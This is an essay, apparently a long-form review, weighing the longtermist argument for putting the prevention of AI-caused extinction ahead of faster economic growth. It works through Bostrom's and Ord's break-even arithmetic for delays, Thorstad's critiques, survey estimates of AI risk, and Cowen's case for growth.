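# The longtermist case for putting AI extinction risk before faster growth

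## The argument from the size of the future

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up economic growth, medical research and other technical progress. Many people who study it think it could also cause human extinction. Measures to reduce that risk, such as longer testing, limits on computing power or an international pause, tend to delay growth and the other benefits as well.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future are a main moral priority, or the main one, because most people who could ever live would live in that future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare the roughly 5,000 years of recorded history with how long humanity might last. If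 humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and stars will keep forming for trillions.

Those future people count only under certain moral assumptions. On an impersonal view, such as total utilitarianism, an additional good life is a gain, and its absence is a loss even though nobody would be there to miss it. A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The longtermist case for safety starts from the impersonal view and rejects pure time discounting, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later.

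### Why speed first seems to win

The best-known statement of the case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many lives go unlived because humanity has not yet settled space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. At that rate, one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, and the whole supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second. A second estimate does not depend on people being able to live in computers. It assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star, which gives 10²³ people at a time and a loss of more than 10¹³ (ten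 trillion) lives per second.

On a utilitarian view, these figures seem to imply that speeding up the settlement of space would do more good than anything else. An invention that brought settlement forward by one second would add more lives than any charity has ever saved.

However, Bostrom argues that extinction would be a far greater loss than delay, because if humanity destroyed itself before settling space, none of these lives would exist. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anybody could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future. By Bostrom's reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a standard utilitarian, reducing that risk therefore becomes "priority number one, two, three and four".

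### The break-even rule

Bostrom does not print the calculation behind the 10 million years, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that humanity's future, if it survives, would last T years, that each year would be worth about the same, and that the whole would be worth V. A delay of D years then costs D/T of V. A measure that cuts the risk of catastrophe by r gains rV in expectation. The V appears on both sides and drops out, so the delay is worth accepting if

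r > D/T.

With T at a billion years and r at one percentage point, the two sides balance when D is 10 million years. Stars will shine for much longer than a billion years, hence Bostrom's "over". (The rule is a little too strict on delay. If p is the chance of survival without the measure, the exact condition is (p + r)(T − D) > pT, and when p is one half, about half the cut in risk is enough.)

For a delay of ten years the rule gives these thresholds:

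| Length of the future at stake | Cut in risk that justifies a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 million (a millionth of a percentage point) |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 (a thousandth of a percentage point) |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100 (one percentage point) |

Almost any measure that works at all would pass in the first two rows. In the last row, reasonable people could disagree about whether a given pause would achieve enough to pass. Much of the later dispute is about which row humanity is in.

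The rule also depends on the future having a fixed end. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord pictures the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things are going over time. Delay slides the curve to the right, and whatever slides past the end date is lost. If the curve is still rising at the end, the share lost is greater than D/T. If a civilisation spread in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it filled would grow with the cube of time, and the loss would be about four times D/T, or 4 in 100 million for a ten-year delay in a billion-year future. If there is no fixed end, the same history happens later and no value is lost.

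The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so each year some galaxies pass beyond the reach of any ship that could leave Earth. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion per year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a more detailed calculation. About 20 billion galaxies remain within reach, and three are lost each year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of them, and waiting 100 million years about 2 per cent. On this measure, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of some 50 million years, and a ten-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 500 million. The estimate rests on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits could change if physicists replace it. It also counts only how much humanity could reach, not how long humanity could enjoy it.

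In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Nick Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from changing the world's trajectory, meaning the path along which the future unfolds. Thomas Edison sped up development when he invented the light bulb, since someone else would have invented it a little later. The framers of the United States Constitution changed the trajectory, since they could easily have written a different document and their choices still shape government today. Faster growth that only brings the same future forward is a speed-up, and D/T measures its value. Growth that also raised or lowered the chance of catastrophe would change the trajectory, and economists disagree about whether growth makes catastrophe more or less likely.

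### Maxipok, and why stopping for good is no answer

Ten years after the first paper, Bostrom made the case without relying on space travel in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. His reason was that only the second war would prevent the rest of human history. If the possible span of civilisation were a day, its history so far would take up a fraction of a second.

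Bostrom estimates how many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a programme that was certain to save a million people.

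From this he draws a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and grants that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from the more familiar maximin rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. No action can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so the worst outcome is always extinction, and under maximin everyone should simply enjoy themselves while there is time.

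Maxipok requires more than avoiding extinction, because Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, rise and collapse repeatedly, or level off somewhat above its present level because a stable global regime blocked further change. Humanity would then lose nearly all the future value on which the argument is based, and it might still die out when the ageing sun makes Earth uninhabitable. A longtermist can therefore accept a long pause on a dangerous technology but has to oppose a permanent one.

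Bostrom uses a rocket to explain what this means for sustainability. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for years or coast through space for a very long time, but it cannot stay in mid-air for long. Reducing its thrust until it just hovers would keep it in place for longer, but it would then run out of fuel and crash. Bostrom thinks humanity is in mid-air and needs a sustainable trajectory more than a sustainable state. By that standard, a rate of growth is not safe just because the world could keep it up for centuries. Its safety also depends on where it leads and how much danger the world passes through on the way. Bostrom says that nobody knows the best path.

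### Discounting, adding up and tiny chances

The argument is most vulnerable to discounting the future. At a pure discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one life today counts as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now, and the next billion years are together worth no more than about a century at today's value. A ten-year delay then gives up roughly 9.5 per cent of the future's value, and few safety measures could reduce extinction risk enough to make up for that. Bostrom allows in his 2003 paper that "some degree" of discounting would leave the conclusion standing, but the rate has to be very small. At a thousandth of one per cent a year, a ten-year delay gives up one part in 10,000.

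Utilitarians have generally rejected pure discounting. The 21,000 lives illustrate the reason, since it is hard to see how a date could make a person matter that much less. Discounting for the chance that the future never arrives is different, and easier to defend. As Bostrom notes, the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics, allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. If that rate never fell, humanity's expected future would last about a thousand years, the figure in the bottom row of the table. The impersonal argument therefore depends on the yearly risk falling at some point.

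The case for putting extinction risk before faster growth depends less than one might expect on the assumption that value adds up without limit. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi of the research group Forethought discuss the alternative in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free, peaceful and very happy. Hardly anyone would swap a guarantee of that for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Perhaps, then, value has a ceiling and such a society is already near it. But a ceiling makes delay matter less, because a civilisation that will get close to it anyway loses very little by starting late, while one that goes extinct still loses everything. A ceiling does weaken the claim that the future far outweighs every present concern.

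MacAskill and Assadi doubt that there is such a ceiling. It would make the value of an act today depend on how many happy beings live in distant galaxies, which seems absurd. Suffering also does not seem to have a limit, even if happiness might. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so anyone who accepts the ceiling and gives even slightly more than a 1 in 10²² chance to a future devoted to suffering would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

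Then there is the worry that philosophers call fanaticism: letting a minute probability of vast value outweigh a sure and substantial good. The forum post *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* describes a donor who can save someone from malaria for certain or fund research that is practically sure to yield nothing. If the research has a big enough prize attached, a calculation of expected value favours it, and would still do so if the malaria money could save a billion people. Bostrom's 2013 paper contains reasoning of just this kind. A future of simulated minds might hold 10⁵² lives. Give that estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, and cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is still worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own text gives a lower product, 10²⁰, but the inputs multiply to the larger one.)

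Defenders reply that the case for AI safety does not depend on such probabilities. When Bostrom wrote in 2013, estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question, though he stressed how subjective they were. One person's contribution may shift the odds by only one in a million, but the forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure and protect themselves against risks of that size. Ignoring such risks as a rule would also go wrong when the rule was applied repeatedly. In the post's example, looking both ways before crossing a road prevents only a few accidents per million crossings, but deaths would soon mount up if a whole population stopped doing it.

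I think this reply is sound when the chance of making a difference is at least one in a million, but that it doesn't answer the calculation involving 10⁵² lives.

The choice between speed and safety does not require that sum, because the size of the future cancels out of the break-even rule, leaving only its length relative to the delay. The huge numbers matter when someone weighs a distant future against benefits to people alive today. Bostrom has since taken up that comparison from a person-affecting perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

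### If AI took humanity's place

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that an AI system that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave an empty planet. Matthew Barnett expects that such systems would go on to found their own civilisation and settle space. Barnett calls the deaths of eight billion people an absolute disaster, but in Barnett's view the 10²³ later lives would still be lived, by AIs instead of humans.

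Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which leaves room for successors of another kind. They could in principle carry on everything worth having, but they could also waste it. Bostrom's example is a rich and capable civilisation of machines without consciousness, in which nobody enjoys the wealth. Barnett thinks it is confused to suppose that only biological matter can support minds that count. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* attributes the usual argument for delay to a preference for the human species rather than to impartial concern for welfare.

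Even conscious machines might be miserable, or might use the galaxies for things of little worth. If AI successors would on average achieve half of what humanity would have, a takeover would lose half the future's value. Under the break-even rule, the threshold for a ten-year delay in a billion-year future would then only double, to 2 in 100 million. To raise it to a full percentage point, one would have to expect the successors to do as well as humanity to within one part in a million. Someone who expects them to do at least as well can reject the argument outright, but that is a strong claim to be confident in.

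Barnett's second point is harder to answer with arithmetic. A delay helps the far future only if it lowers the chance that things ever go wrong. If it postpones the same handover to the same machines, the reduction in risk, r, is zero. Barnett adds that experts cannot reliably forecast the effects of housing policy over thirty years, and sees no reason to trust forecasts over billions of years. The long-term effects of extinction are unusually predictable because it is permanent, but whether a particular pause would prevent it is as uncertain as most policy questions.

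### Futures between the best and the worst

In 2013, Beckstead objected that maxipok divides futures into only two categories. He accepted that Bostrom had shown that changing where the world is heading matters more than getting there sooner. But he argued that Bostrom had not shown that preventing existential catastrophe is the best change to make, since better laws or values might also last and might be easier to bring about. Bostrom replied by email that the concept of existential risk is useful to the extent that likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that many reasonably good civilisations might drift towards the best one over time.

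MacAskill and Assadi name this assumption Dichotomy and reject it. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would lock in authoritarian control and make all of later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value of the future is 0.99 of what it could be without the government and 0.95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government.

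They consider several ways to defend Dichotomy. Surviving societies might all converge on something near the best, but an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Value might have a low upper limit, but this idea faces the problems with suffering described above. Or the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that every future has either close to the greatest possible value or close to none. They are agnostic about this last idea, but reply that different groups may divide up space, some using their share superbly and others badly, so the total could land anywhere in between.

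This matters only if some events short of extinction have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think some values or institutions are at least as likely to be locked in permanently this century as humanity is to go extinct. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital systems can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against the original. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on any event where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by a thousandth or more.

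One reader of *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that maxipok is a heuristic, so a single failure does not refute it; it should be judged by how often it does better than other rules. The same reader suspects that most lasting mistakes would leave a future less than a tenth as good as it might have been, in which case they already qualify as existential catastrophes. Another reader points out that China, Russia and the United States could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent. These are good reasons to keep maxipok as a working rule, but they do not refute the example of the world government.

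The criticism does little to support faster growth, because a head start is still worth only D/T. MacAskill and Assadi even list international agreements that would slow AGI among the ways to give humanity more time to decide well. But the criticism does mean that a safety measure must also make up for any damage it does to the quality of the future. If it makes the surviving future worse by a fraction q, it has to cut the risk by roughly D/T + q, and q can easily be the larger part. A ten-year delay in a billion-year future loses one part in 100 million of its value. If the institutions that enforced the delay left the future a tenth of one per cent worse, that loss would be 100,000 times as large.

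## How likely catastrophe is and whether safety would last

Whether a delay passes the break-even rule depends on how much risk AI poses, how much of that risk the delay would remove, and how long humanity would last if it survived AI.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest risk was unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at about 1 in 10. Ord gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, climate change and nuclear war 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000.

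Ord's figure for AI is a judgement, not the output of a model. He started from what he took to be the general view among experts, that there was about an even chance of developing AI agents within a century that could outperform people at almost every task. He then considered how likely such agents would be to take control of the future, given how hard it seemed to align them with human values. An even chance of developing such agents, and a 1 in 5 chance of losing control to them if they were developed, would give a risk of 1 in 10. He rounded most of his estimates to the nearest factor of ten.

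Four years later, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) did not change the numbers. He thought the developments in AI were mixed, with "no clear direction for the overall risk". Language models had been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, and unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in the book, they were not inherently agents. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other. Developers have since turned language models into agents, which weakens one of his reasons for reassurance.

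### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 participants had recently published at leading AI venues. The organisers asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Nearly half gave at least 10 per cent.

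Another 661 researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance. The survey's forecasts of AI progress were much more inconsistent. Researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116.

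Superforecasters, people with a good record on short-range forecasting questions, are less worried. Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave 3 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 10 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 per cent among superforecasters and 6 per cent among experts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the researchers behind the tournament.

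The superforecasters' good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI. Longterm Wiki's entry *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust them about extinction, since someone can misjudge how fast a technology will arrive and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

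Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the researchers' question before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers answers from 241 models from 33 developers. Their agreement adds little, because they learned from human writing, including writing about this subject.

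These results show that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI. They don't establish that the risk is 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 20, because nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past extinctions. This uncertainty hardly matters for the break-even rule in a billion-year future, since all of these figures are far larger than the required cut of 1 in 100 million.

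### How much of the risk a delay would remove

The size of the risk sets only an upper limit on what a delay could achieve. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June of that year, comes closest to estimating how the speed of AI progress affects the risk. The institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if AI by 2030 matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work.

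Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on that scale.

The gap of eight percentage points does not measure the benefit of a pause, because the experts compared two worlds in which AI happens to advance at different speeds, and progress might be slow simply because the technology is hard. Enforcing a pause could also cause harms that neither scenario includes, or development could move elsewhere. And a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would usually leave survivors who could rebuild.

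AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 per cent chose slower progress, 39 per cent faster and 27 per cent the current speed. Someone can believe the risk is substantial and still doubt that slowing down would reduce it.

### Thorstad's model

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that the risk of extinction is high. But he argues that high risk makes preventing extinction less valuable than longtermists suppose, because a humanity in constant danger can expect only a short future.

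His starting point is a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. This r is a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the centuries, each weighted by the chance of getting through it, gives the expected value of the future:

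v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does not affect later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it has the value of that century, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The programme raises the chance of getting all this by fr, so its value is

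fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the programme lowers the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. This adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v, or a tenth of one century's value. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century's value.

At this level of risk, the expected future is about five centuries, counting the present one, and ten years is 2 per cent of that. To break even, a ten-year delay must therefore cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, two million times more than in a billion-year future. The break-even rule counts the years of delay as worth nothing, so a pause during which people went on living good lives could achieve less and still be worthwhile. If a pause brought the full eight-point benefit in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and a quarter of the catastrophes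 it prevented would have ended in extinction, it would cut the risk of extinction by two points and only just break even.

Thorstad tries several ways of rescuing the longtermist conclusion. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the same 10 per cent cut is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 such centuries. Making the cut permanent helps surprisingly little. A 10 per cent reduction in the risk of every future century is worth five-ninths of a century, and a 90 per cent one is worth 45 centuries. These benefits are large, but far smaller than the astronomical ones Bostrom described.

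### Three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates, starting with Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁸ lives. This holds only if the cut applies to the risk over humanity's entire future. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent many longtermists assume for this century. Even this seemingly tiny cut would therefore require an enormous and lasting improvement in safety.

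The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophe. Their most favourable model put the cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health. Both calculations use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's unmeasured assumption that the money would cut biological risk by 1 per cent.

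The same point applies to AI. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves roughly 1 in 15. If someone removed the danger from AI completely but the other risks stayed at that level in every century, humanity could expect to last about 1,500 years. A ten-year delay would still have to cut the risk by about two-thirds of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

Thorstad's third complaint is about how longtermists estimate future population. They often multiply the number of people a planet could support by how long it will stay habitable, but people in rich countries have long had too few children to replace themselves. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. This complaint matters less for the choice between speed and safety, because the size of the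 future cancels out of the break-even rule. Thorstad also leaves digital minds out of this part of his argument, and their numbers need not follow human birth rates.

A reader of *There's a typo in the title of this post*, a forum post about the paper, objects in a comment that none of this is moral mathematics, since Thorstad is disputing assumptions about future risk and population. That seems right. Both sides can use the same arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the risk per century will stay high.

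### The time of perils

Longtermists mostly argue that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the current period, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He does not expect humanity to reach it quickly, but thinks that new norms, treaties and institutions could bring substantial progress within decades.

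Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the danger lasts N centuries, a safety programme today pays off mainly by helping humanity reach the safe period, and that part of its value is

fr × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future).

The middle term is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The table shows the value, in centuries of present value, of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent from a starting level of 20 per cent.

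| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even to someone who doubts it. Suppose someone gives it a 5 per cent chance, and expects humanity to last a million years if it is true and 500 years if it is false. The expected future is then about 50,000 years, and a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.02 percentage points. If they give the hypothesis a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected future is about 1,500 years, and the threshold goes back up to about two-thirds of a percentage point. One reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, complains that academic critics of longtermism in general neglect this kind of uncertainty about which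 model is correct. This is a serious gap in Thorstad's case, because he has to show that the hypothesis is very improbable to keep the threshold high, and his arguments mainly show that nobody has established it.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) goes further and argues that the long-run stakes remain immense even if the risk never falls close to zero. Part of this reply appeals to a small chance of infinite value, which makes it vulnerable to the worry about fanaticism. The post also concedes that a longtermist who expected the danger to continue might care more about speeding up space settlement.

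### Why the danger might pass

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought that a civilisation had to spread beyond its home planet to survive. Settling a second planet would help against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession. But Thorstad points out that natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total, and that a colony on Mars would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another's disasters, but reaching other stars would take millennia, and by then the dangerous period would already have lasted too long.

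Better institutions are a more promising route. Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the population that their governments care about by no more than twenty. He thinks this would reduce risk by far less than longtermists need. His reply overlooks rivalry between states, which is itself a source of danger and which an agreement could remove without anybody caring more about distant generations. Thorstad is more convincing when he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. Ord's own account of the Covid pandemic supports that doubt. He says that countries pulled together for a few months, then split along familiar political lines, and that Britain and the United States spent disappointingly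 little on preparing for the next pandemic.

Thorstad also rejects the economic argument that societies buy more safety as they grow richer.

He mentions the possibility that aligned AI could protect humanity from other dangers only in a footnote, which sets it aside as too complex for the paper. An earlier essay, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), is more careful and claims only that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak. Commenting on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the later paper, Larks objects that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thinks it is wishful to expect AI to bring every risk close to zero forever. If AI permanently halved a 20 per cent risk, the value of the future would rise only from four centuries to nine.

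In the same discussion, Wei Dai asks what could keep the risk at 10 per cent a century indefinitely. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, new inventions can no longer surprise it, and it can build defences against each known threat. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or none that anyone would pay for, and Wei Dai puts the chance of that at perhaps 20 per cent. This is the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, though it assumes that whoever runs the defences can be trusted with them. Even someone who found it far less persuasive than Wei Dai does could easily give the hypothesis a 5 per cent chance, which is enough to lower the threshold to 1 in 5,000.

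If only aligned AI can end the other dangers, a pause also leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. Ord's estimate for the other dangers, 1 in 15 per century, comes to about 0.7 per cent per decade, so a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.7 percentage points just to keep the total risk the same.

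## Whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk

The break-even rule assumes that a delay loses time but increases safety. Some economists think slower growth can also reduce safety, because it keeps humanity poorer and in an already dangerous world for longer. If they are right, a ten-year pause does far more harm than the rule implies.

### Cowen's case for growth

Like longtermists, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, refuses to discount future wellbeing. But in his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which he summarised for Cato Unbound (2019), he argues that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting absolute human rights. His main reason is that growth compounds. A country that adds two percentage points to its growth rate will be three times as rich after 55.5 years as it would otherwise have been. If the United States had grown one percentage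 point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. Cowen counts leisure, health and environmental sustainability as part of wealth. He says the book's weakest point is the fear that progress does not last.

Economic growth cannot compound for as long as longtermists hope humanity will last. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply income by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Income has to level off long before then, and a society that grows faster will reach the plateau sooner. If the future lasts T years, reaching the plateau D years sooner adds roughly D/T of the future's total value, and T could be a billion. Cowen seems to accept this point. According to notes on his Foresight Institute talk *Stubborn Attachments*, existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales,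 and his argument works best on more modest ones.

Cowen also gives extinction special weight. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (Cato Unbound, 2019), he considers a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value in the galaxy and a 49 per cent chance of losing it all. Anyone who maximises expected value should accept, since 0.51 × 2 is slightly more than 1, even though taking the bet ten times in a row would leave only about a 1 in 840 chance of having anything left. Cowen would refuse the bet. He offers no general rule for cases where growth and survival conflict, but thinks better institutions usually help with both.

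In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) favours going ahead with AI and recommends "radical agnosticism" about where it will lead. Nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, and he thinks every specific forecast about AI, including extinction, is unlikely to come true. He still supports AI safety work and has funded some of it. But he argues that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that China will take the lead if America waits. He returned to the point about China in a March 2026 column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*.

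Agnosticism supports speed less than Cowen suggests, because someone who cannot predict the effects of AI has no basis for putting the extinction risk below the tiny threshold at which faster growth breaks even, given a billion-year future. His point about China is more serious, because an American pause would not reduce the risk if a rival would build the same systems just as soon and no more carefully.

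### Whether progress moves the end date

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord considers a burst of faster progress that puts science, technology, institutions and values all one year ahead of where they would have been. The usual argument for speeding up progress is that life keeps getting better, so people in every later year would be better off. Ord points out that this argument leaves out how humanity's history ends.

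Whether faster progress is beneficial can depend on whether it also brings forward the end of civilisation. Imagine a civilisation that lasts five years, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If it advances by a year and still ends on the same date, it gets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20, because it skips its worst year and gains a better one at the end. But if its own progress causes its end, for instance through a weapon that it is bound to invent and use, the end also comes a year earlier, and it gets only 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

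Faster progress would not change when an asteroid or the ageing of the sun would end humanity, but it might bring forward an end caused by nuclear war, exhausted resources or accumulated bureaucracy. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he does not claim that progress is bad. He complains that historians and economists who praise progress rarely consider whether it might also hasten humanity's end.

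However, the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. In the example, advancing gains 5 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves with progress, so it is a good bet unless the chance of a moving end is above five in six. By the same reasoning, if the end does move with progress, a ten-year pause loses nothing and adds ten years at the present quality of life.

Advocates of progress have several replies, some of which Ord discusses. They could discount the future, but then the case for progress rests on impatience, and Ord compares it to robbing tomorrow to pay for today. They could say that technology protects people from natural disasters, but natural risks are much smaller than those technology has created. They could also argue that progress is better than complete stagnation, which Ord's argument doesn't rule out. The most developed reply is that faster progress can make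 catastrophe less likely ever to happen.

### Getting through the danger faster

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), starts with state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year they exist brings another chance of war. In the paper's notation, A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X).

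Technology passes through each level once if it keeps advancing, so the sum can run over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

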